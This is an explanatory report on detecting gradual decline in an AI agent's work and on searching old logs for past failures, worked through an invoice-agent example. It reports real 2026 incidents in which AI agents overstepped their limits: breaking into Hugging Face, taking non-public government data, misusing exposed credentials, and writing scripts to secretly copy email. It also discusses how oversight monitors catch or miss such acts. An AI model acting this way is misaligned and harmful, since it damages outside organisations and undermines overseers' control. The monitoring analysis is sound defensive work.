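These correlations come from tests in which judges chose the better of two answers, so the figures for invoices could be quite different. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers. A hundred random invoices would probably contain no errors, so the company would need to add known errors to the sample to find out which errors all its reviewers miss.

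## Detecting gradual change in an agent's work

A clerk can find a wrong payment by comparing invoices with contracts, but a slow decline in an agent's work is easier to see in its record over several months. A change detector is a statistical rule that raises an alarm when a measured quantity departs from its earlier pattern. It needs only one number a day, such as how many of the agent's ledger entries staff corrected.

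### What can change while the code stays the same

The invoice agent's work depends on more than its code. Its inputs change when a supplier introduces a new discount, and its memory changes whenever it writes a supplier record that it will read later. A connected system can also change, for example if the supplier database starts returning last year's rates. The company rents the agent's model from a provider, which can alter or replace the model without telling anyone.

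In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each one model offered by one provider, to find out how often providers change their models. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an agent that uses one endpoint would have a 58% chance of at least one change in a year. The rate varied a lot between providers, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes. No provider confirmed a change, and a change in these probabilities doesn't show that the model has become worse at a task such as reading invoices.

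Another test works even if the provider hides these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts for which a model's two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable, because even a tiny change to the model can then change which one it outputs. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry in which the provider reported redirecting requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

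Some changes in an agent's work are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers from 5 August. A routine adjustment on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Early complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

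The software around a model can change as well. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes in March and April 2026 made its coding agent worse. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one had a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, and one told the model to keep its answers short. The changes also affected agents built with Anthropic's development kit, but not companies that called the model directly. A company therefore has to know which of its supplier's products its agent depends on.

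### Adding up small pieces of evidence

Page introduced the cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). Suppose the accounts staff normally correct four of the agent's ledger entries a day, mostly invoices booked to the wrong department, and the company wants to know if this rises to six. The detector works in four steps:

1. Calculate how much more likely today's count would be at an average of six than at an average of four, and take the logarithm. This is the day's evidence for a change.
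2. Add it to the running total.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total reaches a threshold b.

If the corrections occur independently, the number per day follows a Poisson distribution, and the evidence from a day with x corrections is

evidence = x × ln(6 ÷ 4) − (6 − 4) = 0.405x − 2

A day with five corrections is almost neutral. The company can therefore use a simpler version, which subtracts 5 from each day's count and raises an alarm when the total reaches 10:

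| Day | Corrections | Corrections minus 5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | +3 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | +1 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | +4 | 9 |
| 10 | 7 | +2 | 11 (alarm) |

No single day here would have worried anyone, because even at the normal rate, a day with nine or more corrections occurs about once every seven weeks.

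The reset keeps a long good period from hiding a later problem. Without it, 100 normal days would lower the evidence to about −38, and it would take nearly three months of work at the worse rate to bring it back to zero.

### False alarms against delay

Two averages describe how well a detector works. The mean time between false alarms is how long it runs before raising an alarm when nothing has changed. The mean detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both times.

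Let K₁ be the average daily evidence after the change and K₀ the average daily evidence against a change before it. Then, approximately,

mean detection delay = (b + e^−b − 1) ÷ K₁

mean time between false alarms = (e^b − b − 1) ÷ K₀

For a rise from 4 to 6, K₁ is 0.433 and K₀ is 0.378. A threshold of 4.97 gives one false alarm a year and a delay of 9.2 days. For a rise from 4 to 4.4, K₁ is only 0.019, so each day provides far less evidence and the delay is about 10 weeks.

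| Mean time between false alarms | Delay for a rise from 4 to 6 | Delay for a rise from 4 to 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| 1 year | 9 days | 73 days |
| 10 years | 14 days | 171 days |

The interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows roughly in proportion to it, so reducing false alarms adds little delay when the change is large. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) reports a test with correlated data in which extending the interval from 50 to 10,000 observations lengthened the delay only from 2.8 to 4.1. A company with many agents may need a long interval. If it has 50 detectors that each raise one false alarm a year, somebody has to investigate about one a week.

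The formulas assume that the total reaches the threshold exactly, but it usually exceeds it. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses a correction by Siegmund that adds 1.166 standard deviations to the threshold in the calculation. For the simple version with a threshold of 10, solving the equations for every possible running total gives about 420 days between false alarms and a delay of just under 10 days, close to the figures above. But a company that used the uncorrected threshold of 4.97, which corresponds to about 12 corrections, would get a false alarm only about every three years and wait nearly 12 days for a real alarm. The company should therefore simulate normal days and adjust the threshold before relying on it. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) also suggests estimating the false-alarm interval by simulation.

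Adding up evidence over many days is much faster than waiting for one bad day. An alarm that goes off at 11 corrections in a day also gives about one false alarm a year, but it takes an average of 23 days to detect the rise to 6 and 176 days to detect the rise to 4.4. If the company knows the average before and after the change, no rule with the same interval between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) credits the proof to Moustakides.

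Improving a detector's evidence can help more than improving how it adds that evidence up. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared detectors that look for when a model starts inventing facts, all with the same interval between false alarms. A better score for each token cut the detection delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding up the scores cut it by another 4.5. For the invoice agent, counting errors accurately would probably help more than using a better formula to add them up.

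The company also has to choose what size of change to look for. A detector set for a rise to 6 corrections a day takes about 100 days to find a rise to 4.4, because an average of 4.4 still counts as evidence that nothing has changed. A detector set for 4.4 finds a rise to 6 in about 13 days, compared with 9 for the detector set for 6. If small changes matter, setting the detector for a small change adds only a few days to the time it takes to find a larger one.

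If the count falls, a detector set for a rise can sound even less often than its usual rate of false alarms. This could happen if the staff came to trust the agent and corrected only three entries a day, although it made as many mistakes as before. *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites earlier work noting that a badly matched detector's delay can exceed its false-alarm interval. A second running total, set to detect a fall, would catch the loss of attention.

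The same arithmetic shows why the server bug was hard to notice while it was small. If the invoice agent had sent 0.8% of its 400 daily invoices to the wrong servers, and one in eight of those had needed a correction, corrections would have risen from 4 to 4.4 a day. The detector would have needed about 73 days to detect that increase, whereas the bug lasted 30 days before Anthropic corrected the routing.

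### A failure present from the first day

A change detector can't find a failure that was already there when monitoring began. If the agent has misread the same discount since its first day, the two wrong invoices a day are part of the normal pattern. They also never appear among the corrections, because nobody notices them. The detector would correctly report a stable process while the company kept losing £120 a day.

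The company therefore has to compare a sample of invoices from the baseline period with the contracts, because the work could have been consistently wrong. For instance, if all 53 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored daily had a fault at the start, a test for changes would not have revealed it.

The baseline also has to be long enough. If the company estimates the normal rate of four corrections a day from 20 days of data, the standard error is √(4 ÷ 20) = 0.45, which is more than the rise from 4 to 4.4. With 100 days, it is 0.2. A detector that starts after three weeks can find large changes, but it can't reliably distinguish a 10% rise from a baseline that was slightly too low.

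### A baseline that follows the drift

Many monitoring systems compare the latest results with the recent past, which removes seasonal patterns but can hide a slow decline in quality. Suppose the number of corrections per day rises steadily from 4 to 7.65 over a year, an increase of 0.01 each day, and the company compares each week with the previous four. On average, the latest week is only 0.175 corrections a day higher, while random variation in a weekly average is about four times as large. Corrections could almost double without any week looking unusual.

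A detector with a fixed baseline of 4 a day, tuned to detect a rise to 4.4, would find this drift within about three months, while the count was still below 5.

In their hourly study of 189 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues compared each set of 24 samples with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This method is good at detecting when a provider has swapped one model for another, but it would probably miss a model that changed slightly every day. The 37 changes they reported are therefore poor evidence about slow drift in either direction. They mention CUSUM as an alternative worth trying.

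Fixed baselines have their own problem, because the business changes for good reasons. If the company doubles its invoices to 800 a day, it should expect eight corrections instead of four. The detector can allow for this by using rates. At a normal rate of 1% and a worse rate of 1.5%, a day with n invoices and x corrections gives

evidence = 0.405x − 0.005n

When the company needs a new baseline, a person should approve it, record the reason and keep the old chart running for comparison. Otherwise, each yearly update can make that year's decline part of the new baseline, where it no longer shows up as a change.

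### Outcomes that arrive months later

A company discovers some errors only when a supplier disputes a payment. If all disputes about a day's invoices arrive within 90 days, and the company waits that long before counting them, a rise from 4 to 6 takes about 99 days to detect. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated this problem for a model that makes predictions about mental health. When outcomes were available immediately, a detector based on the model's precision raised an alarm soon after performance began to decline, but with realistic delays of months to years, it raised no alarm during the simulation.

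Watching the model's inputs didn't help detect the drift. The simulation tracked 22 kinds of input, and the occasional alerts had no relation to the size of the drift. Some appeared before anything had changed. Similarly, an invoice with a new discount can look much like any other, even though the right way to process it has changed.

Another substitute is the model's confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses an open-source method from NannyML that estimates accuracy from the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. This works if those probabilities match how often the answers are right. When the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, the method typically overestimates performance. An agent that confidently misreads a new discount would therefore appear accurate.

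Counting early outcomes is a better shortcut. Suppose a fifth of disputes arrive within 14 days of payment. The company can compare the number of disputes in those 14 days for each day's invoices with the same count for older invoices. If total disputes per day's invoices rise from 4 to 6, the early count rises from 0.8 to 1.2, which takes about 29 days to detect with one false alarm a year. Including the 14-day wait, the delay is 43 days instead of 99. The method fails if suppliers start complaining earlier or later than before, so the company should still check the full counts when they arrive.

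An agent's decisions can keep some outcomes from ever arriving. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) separates late outcomes from missing ones, and shows that a simple estimate of accuracy is biased if the model's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Suppliers complain about underpayments much more than overpayments, so if an agent that used to underpay starts to overpay, disputes fall while its work gets no better. Waiting longer won't correct this, so the company has to check a random sample of invoices, regardless of what the agent decided.

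### Tests that allow a look every day

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate is meant for one look at the data. If the company runs one on each day's corrections, it should expect a false alarm about every 20 days. Researchers have recently developed tests that stay valid however often someone looks at the data and whenever they stop.

One way to understand them is as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The company starts with an imaginary £1 and multiplies it each day by

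(probability of today's count at an average of 6) ÷ (probability at an average of 4)

A day with four corrections multiplies the money by 0.68, and a day with nine multiplies it by 5.2. If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair and the chance that £1 ever grows to £20 is at most 5%. The company can therefore check the total every day and raise an alarm when it reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the agent's whole life.

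The logarithm of this money is the CUSUM total without the reset, so a long good period makes a later change hard to find. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) solves this by restarting its test, much like CUSUM. It monitors models that predict which borrowers will default, and takes the number of defaults each month as given. A recession that raised defaults for all borrowers would not by itself set off the alarm, but a model that had become worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones could. The invoice company could likewise distinguish a busy month from a change in the kinds of invoices that go wrong.

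Such a test can remain valid when outcomes arrive late. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that the guarantee still holds if the company processes outcomes in the order they arrive, fixes each bet before seeing the next batch, and the delays don't depend on the outcomes. The proof also assumes that errors are independent of one another. Supplier disputes violate the condition about delays, because their timing depends on the kind of error. Random checks by a clerk who always takes a week would meet that condition.

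CUSUM also assumes that observations are independent, but one new discount can cause ten corrections on the same day, and month-end invoices may always be harder. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes looking for a change in the distribution of new data given the earlier data. As a simple version, the company could count at most one correction per supplier per day and use a separate baseline for month-end.

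### Do agents drift?

There is good evidence that models and the software around them change, but most of it concerns sudden changes. There is much less evidence that an agent gets steadily worse over months when nothing else changes, and much of the research on "drift" measures something different.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "drift" to mean that an agent exceeds its permissions during a task. The rate at which this happened barely varied for any model across four runs of the tasks. The fault is persistent, so a detector that looks for changes would miss it. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured nine models and found that their success fell with the number of steps in a task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 60-step task succeeds 55% of the time. But each new task starts afresh, so this result doesn't imply that the invoice agent will process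 its 30,000th invoice worse than its first.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) addresses long periods and reports that success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in agents that drifted. All 847 workflows were simulated, so the figures reflect the simulation's assumptions, not the behavior of any deployed agent. The comparison is also partly circular, because Rath identified drifting agents with an index that includes how often people had to intervene, then reported that drifting agents needed more intervention.

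Real agents have been observed only for short periods. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a persistent agent whose memory carries over between sessions, but the deployment lasted 23 days, and the paper calls the evidence limited. At the invoice agent's rates, 23 days would be enough to notice a rise from 4 to 6 corrections, but not from 4 to 4.4.

### The claim of inevitable disorder

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* makes a much stronger claim, that agents without outside controls inevitably become more disordered. Its author, Liu, defines disorder as a weighted average of three shortfalls: information lost between agents, inaccurate work, and inconsistency between sessions. According to Liu, it grows exponentially:

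disorder after t rounds = starting disorder × e^(αt)

The formula can't hold for long, because disorder is a weighted average of shortfalls between 0 and 1 and so can't exceed 1. With Liu's α of 0.0046, disorder doubles about every 150 rounds, so an agent that started at 0.1 would reach 1 after 500 rounds. One of the paper's graphs uses an α of 0.040 for the same unprotected condition, and at that rate disorder would double every 17 rounds.

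The paper reports more than 40,000 trials, but most of them test something other than gradual change. In one scenario, about 87% of the information survived when one agent passed it to another. Two programs writing to the same data without a lock corrupted it in 72% of trials, and ten programs did so in 98%. Agents also failed to restore an earlier state when they had no way to do so. These are real problems that programmers have long used locks and backups to deal with, but none of the results shows an agent getting worse with age.

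The share of information that survived was 87.40% in the experiment with 3,000 trials and 87.36% in the one with 10,000. Liu reasonably takes this stability as a sign that the measurement is reliable, but running more short trials does not measure how an agent changes over months. Less information survived as the number of hand-offs increased, which resembles Mittal's finding about long tasks.

Inconsistency between sessions is the part of the definition most relevant to a standing job, but the experiments include no results for it. Elsewhere, Liu states that agents followed 94% of their rules in the first 10 sessions and 61% in sessions 180 to 200. This would be important evidence of drift, but Liu doesn't explain the scoring or say whether the tasks, rules or memory changed in between. Liu also developed the paper's recommended remedy, which scored 100% in several of the tests, so an independent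 replication would be especially valuable.

Memory is the most plausible cause of gradual decline, because it lets one session's mistakes affect the next. The invoice company can test this every month by giving two copies of the agent the same 100 old invoices with known answers, one copy with the memory the agent had at the start and the other with its current memory. If only the copy with the current memory gets worse, the supplier records in that memory are probably the cause. If both get worse, the model or the software around it has probably changed. If neither gets worse but corrections are still rising, the company should check its new invoices and connected systems.

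## Searching old logs for failures nobody noticed

A change detector monitors an agent's work only from the day the detector is switched on. When a company discovers a failure that began earlier, it also needs to know what else the agent got wrong in the meantime. In a lookback review, the company searches records of past activity for other failures, then establishes when each began, what it affected and who needs to know. The main public example is the review OpenAI conducted after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

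### From one wrong payment to all of them

Suppose a clerk finds on day 90 that the invoice agent has overpaid a supplier by £60. The company then works through five steps:

1. Fix the period to search, and stop the automatic deletion of logs from it.
2. Run a cheap filter over every record in the period.
3. Examine the records the filter keeps.
4. Trace each failure back to its onset and forward to every record it touched.
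5. Notify everyone affected.

Stopping log deletion is urgent. If the company deletes logs after 90 days, it will lose the oldest seven days of remaining logs by waiting a week, and it needs those to find out when the error began. The search should cover the period from the last date when independent evidence, such as an audit, showed that the agent's work was correct, or from the agent's first day if there is no such evidence. It should run to the present because the agent may still be making the mistake.

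In 90 days the agent has processed 36,000 invoices, 3,600 of them with a discount. Searching for the kind of discount the clerk noticed finds the 180 wrong payments and costs almost nothing, but it would miss any other kind the agent misreads. Checking the other 3,420 discounted invoices at £2 each would cost £6,840. The company can first check a random 300 of them for £600. If all 300 are right, then by the rule of three the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, which means at most 34 wrong invoices, or about £2,050 at £60 each. Checking the rest would then cost more than it could recover. This reasoning would be a poor guide for leaked salary files, because a single missed case can be serious.

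Finding when an error began can be quick. Suppose the agent has handled 1,000 invoices with this discount and, from some point on, got every one wrong. The clerk checks the middle invoice. If it is right, the error began later, and if it is wrong, the error began there or earlier. Halving the remaining range each time finds the first wrong invoice in about 10 checks. The clerk has to check each invoice against the contract in force on its date, or a change in terms will look like a mistake.

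Halving is risky if the error is intermittent. If the agent misreads only half of these invoices, one correct payment doesn't show that the error started later. Checking ten neighbouring invoices at each step lowers the chance of being misled to 1 in 1,024 per step, or about 1% over the whole search. The search still requires reading only about 100 invoices instead of 1,000.

Tracing forward works like mapping the agent's reach, except that the company starts from the wrong records and follows only the copies that were actually made. The 180 overpayments lead to 180 wrong ledger entries, three monthly cash forecasts and a quarterly tax return. If the agent also saved the misread discount in a supplier record, the company adds every later payment that relied on that record to the list of affected records. Repairing the records is a separate job that requires this list.

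### What the filter throws away

Suppose an archive holds a million records, 100 of which are failures. Examining a record properly costs £1. A filter costs 1p per record and keeps 1% of all records, including 90% of the failures.

| | Examine everything | Filter first |
|---|---|---|
| Records examined | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Total cost | £1,000,000 | £20,000 |
| Failures found | 100 | 90 |
| Failures among the records examined | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 111 |

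The filter cuts the cost by 98% but misses a tenth of the failures. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure it sees. If it caught only 80% of them, the company would find only 72 failures.

The ten lost failures will probably never be found. They are among 990,000 discarded records, one in every 99,000, so reviewers would have to read about 256,000 at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Finding no failures in a sample of a few hundred discarded records is therefore very little evidence that the filter missed none. To measure what the filter misses, the company has to plant known failures in the archive or test the filter on real ones found some other way. If it keeps the archive, it can run a better filter later.

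People usually build the filter around the failure they have just found. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company used hindsight from its investigation to improve the monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. The company found them very effective at flagging activity related to the incident, and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is believable, but the designers had learned from the incident what to look for, so the result doesn't show how well the monitors would recognise an unfamiliar kind of failure in old logs.

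### Fifty petabytes

OpenAI has to search about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026), citing a Guardian report of 3 October. It uses AI models for the search, which costs more than $500,000 a day, and plans to add computing power. TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* gives the same figures. At $500,000 a day, three months of searching would cost $45 million, or 90 cents per gigabyte.

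OpenAI calculates that if the records were all plain English text, one person would need about 66 million years to read them without a break. A filter that kept 1% would still leave 660,000 years of reading. The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* reports that roughly 100 people were involved in some way in the Hugging Face investigation. If 100 people read for eight hours a day over 60 working days, they could cover about one part in 12 million of the records. The search therefore depends almost entirely on the automated stages, and people see only what those stages pass on.

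The search covers cases where models accessed and changed websites, or handled passwords, API access or other sensitive credentials. These are sensible priorities because such actions can harm outsiders without their knowledge. Such a search would miss an agent that, like the invoice agent, quietly does its assigned work badly.

OpenAI is going back through the records month by month. Mint reports that, according to OpenAI, most cases so far have been of low severity and the work will take months, partly because each case must be verified. The Hugging Face break-in was the most severe case OpenAI had identified by early October, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

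### How many cases there are

The published count of incidents has risen steeply. In an early update, OpenAI reported "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. The Straits Times cited a person briefed on the matter who estimated that the company had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September, and the number was still rising. California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Only 27 of these cases were public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report relaying NBC News.

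The review's figures may not be counts of the same thing, so they don't establish that its findings tripled in two months. For example, OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The Straits Times treats the leak as one disclosure, while Mint describes at least 53 incidents, which would be more than double the mid-September total. The complaint's opening pages don't define a loss of control, and no court has tested its allegations.

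The number of organisations notified is a separate count. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) puts it at over 100 by 26 September. One incident can involve several organisations, and OpenAI says a notification does not mean an agent compromised the recipient's systems.

Responding to the lawsuit, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The second claim has some support, as The Straits Times reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta all searched after the Hugging Face incident and found similar behaviour by their own agents.

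New events are still occurring during the search for old ones. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts a few weeks earlier to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran the scripts or sent any email.

### Action, discovery and notification

The different dates of a failure that affects outsiders are often confused in reports. The developer may discover the failure long after the agent acted, notify the affected organisation later still, and tell the public on another day.

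| Case | Action | Developer discovers it | Developer notifies those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 11–12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| New South Wales government site | June | 29 September | About 1 October | 2 October |
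| Three organisations, Anthropic's agents | From April | After 16 July | – | 30 July |

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the dates for Anthropic's disclosure. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* confirms the number of cases and adds that they occurred during cybersecurity evaluations. The Straits Times reports only that Google and Meta found cases, and gives no dates.

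In the Medicare case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending retrieved non-public data from a government portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". In Australian dates, discovery took 54 days and notification another 29. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives a total of 84 days, because it counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.)

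For those 29 days, OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government system and the system's operator did not. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, but somebody else could have found the same weakness and done worse.

The notification itself was slow to take effect. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies heard of the incident. If a failure counts as discovered only when someone able to act learns of it, the agency discovered the breach on 11 September, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI could easily have improved on this by telephoning the agency's head of security.

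Once OpenAI found the New South Wales intrusion, it handled the case much faster than the other one. In June, its agents had accessed non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September and informed the state after a 48-hour review. Both intrusions happened in June, but the log search reached one about seven weeks after the other. When a company searches an enormous archive, how long each case goes undetected depends partly on the order in which the company checks the logs.

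The order of the search therefore matters. OpenAI says it is giving priority to the most severe cases. The invoice company could likewise search for changed bank details first, since each day of delay may mean another payment to a stranger, and leave the £60 discounts for later.

Early notification also creates work for the organisations notified. OpenAI says it now errs on the side of notifying them, even when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public. As a result, over 100 organisations have had to consider whether something was wrong, often because of an event that did no harm. A two-day check before each notification seems a reasonable compromise, since it removes obvious mistakes and adds little to a three-month delay.

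### Warnings that never reached the right people

The first sign of the Hugging Face incident came well before July. OpenAI's technical report dates the relevant observations:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchange messages with others and use the internet without permission | The significance did not reach those who led the July response |
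| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | A second alarm followed an outage | Staff took the affected service offline, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A third alarm | An investigation that led to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI therefore held relevant evidence about six weeks before the break-in. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight makes such signals look clearer than they were, and OpenAI has not published how many similar observations that spring turned out to be harmless.

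According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. In OpenAI's account, its own alarm on 19 July led it to contact Hugging Face. In either case, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

A lookback should include old alarms, support tickets and staff messages as well as the agent's logs. There are far fewer of these records than log entries, and somebody has already flagged them as odd. The invoice company could search its email for suppliers who mentioned an overpayment or an unexpected credit. The search would take an afternoon and might be enough to show when the discount error began.

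OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, before these rules, staff let the agent continue only because they judged there was no need to stop it.

### What outsiders found first

The Straits Times reports that outside researchers uncovered many of OpenAI's incidents, and that in several the company had not noticed the agents' actions for months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) describes one such investigation, in which the research lab Transluce examined the public records of a website-scanning service that agents had used. Transluce found that the agents had probed three sites for weaknesses in May and June.

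The same records contain a clear case of agent activity from 6 March and weaker evidence from November 2025. The November attempts were cruder, which is partly why it is less certain that the same agents made them. A search that works backwards from the behaviour seen in July may miss cruder attempts from the previous autumn, so several months without a match don't prove that the search has gone back far enough. Similar activity also appeared as late as 16 September, two months after the break-in.

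Transluce's evidence has gaps, because the service also allows private scans and agents could have acted by other routes. It is still valuable as an independent record, and it offers a way to estimate what both searches missed. If two searches are independent,

total failures ≈ found by the first × found by the second ÷ found by both

Suppose the invoice company finds 24 wrong payments by searching its logs and 10 by writing to suppliers, with 8 of them on both lists. The estimated total is 24 × 10 ÷ 8 = 30. The company has found 26 different wrong payments, so about 4 are still undiscovered.

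The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous cases. OpenAI says that much of the activity in Transluce's report overlaps with cases it was already investigating. This overlap would be encouraging if the searches were independent, but Transluce could see only actions that left traces on a public website, and those may also have been the easiest for OpenAI to find. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the estimate without a full list of the company's cases.

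OpenAI has reasons to search its old logs thoroughly, but each case it finds may add to its legal liability. According to The Straits Times, Reuters reported that the company's lawyers discouraged investigators from extending the Hugging Face inquiry to other incidents. OpenAI denies this. An outside check of the search would help settle such doubts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes November agreements that give four evaluators, including METR and Transluce, deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. The evaluators' listed tasks concern OpenAI's models, training, safeguards and monitoring, but don't include an audit of the log search.

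### What the company must have kept

A search can only find what the company recorded and didn't delete. Ezell and colleagues, in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, identify three kinds of information that investigators need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. They argue that public incident reports leave out useful but sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning or browsing history, and that companies should keep this for investigators. For the invoice agent, the archive could contain the following:

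| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Every tool call, with its time, input and result | Which payments and records the agent touched |
| The invoice text and supplier record as the agent read them | Whether the agent misread correct information or received wrong information |
| Each version of the instructions, model and scaffolding | Which change coincided with the onset |
| The agent's permissions on each date | What else it could have reached |
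| The old value of every record it changed | What the record should have contained |

Without the first of these, the company could still find the overpayments by comparing the ledger with contracts, but it could not tell whether the agent had also opened the salary files, because reading a file leaves no trace in the file itself.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. Both articles cover only logs under the provider's or user's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Neither duty applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into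 Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products.

Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so neither article would require the invoice company to keep anything. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market, and that exemption probably covers many of the OpenAI runs under review.

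Six months would have been enough for some of the 2026 cases but not for others. The table compares it with the common limit of 90 days:

| Case | Delay | Logs kept for 90 days | Logs kept for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, action to notification | 83 days | Still there, for one more week | Still there |
| New South Wales site, action to notification | 93–122 days | Gone | Still there |
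| Agent activity of 6 March, action to Transluce's report | 201 days | Gone | Gone |
| Possible agent activity in November 2025, action to Transluce's report | 297–326 days | Gone | Gone |

The affected organisation needs logs as much as the developer does. If Services Australia had deleted its logs after 90 days, it would have lost the record of the breach six days after opening OpenAI's email. The same limit at the New South Wales site would have erased the record before OpenAI discovered the access, and the state would have had only OpenAI's account of what its agents took.

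The retention period should therefore cover the whole sequence:

retention period ≥ longest expected detection delay + time to review and notify + time for those affected to investigate

If the invoice company relies on a yearly audit to find what its other checks miss, an error can go unnoticed for 12 months. The lookback takes another month, and suppliers need a month to check their own books, so the company needs 14 months of logs, or more if the audit might miss the error the first time. At 50 kilobytes per invoice, the agent produces about 7 gigabytes of logs a year, which costs very little to store.

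The archive adds to the possible damage because it contains suppliers' bank details and perhaps passwords that the agent came across. It belongs on the map of the agent's reach as a separate system. The agent's credentials should let it add entries to the archive but not read, change or delete them.

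## Matching permissions and undo periods to detection time

The invoice company can reduce the damage from errors by narrowing what the agent can do or by finding errors sooner. Doing either one well doesn't remove the need for the other.

### Permissions alone or monitoring alone

The argument for relying on tight permissions has three premises:

1. An agent can harm only what its permissions let it change or expose.
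2. A company can remove every permission that the job doesn't require.
3. The permissions that remain are safe to leave unwatched.

The agent still needs monitoring, because the discount error happens entirely within the permissions that remain. The agent has to queue payments to do its job, and it loses £60 by queuing a payment to a real supplier for a real invoice. SiliconANGLE calls such an action "authorized but not appropriate", and gives the example of an agent with approved access to customer records and email that sends the records to the wrong person.

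The argument for relying on monitoring also has three premises:

1. Every harmful action leaves a trace.
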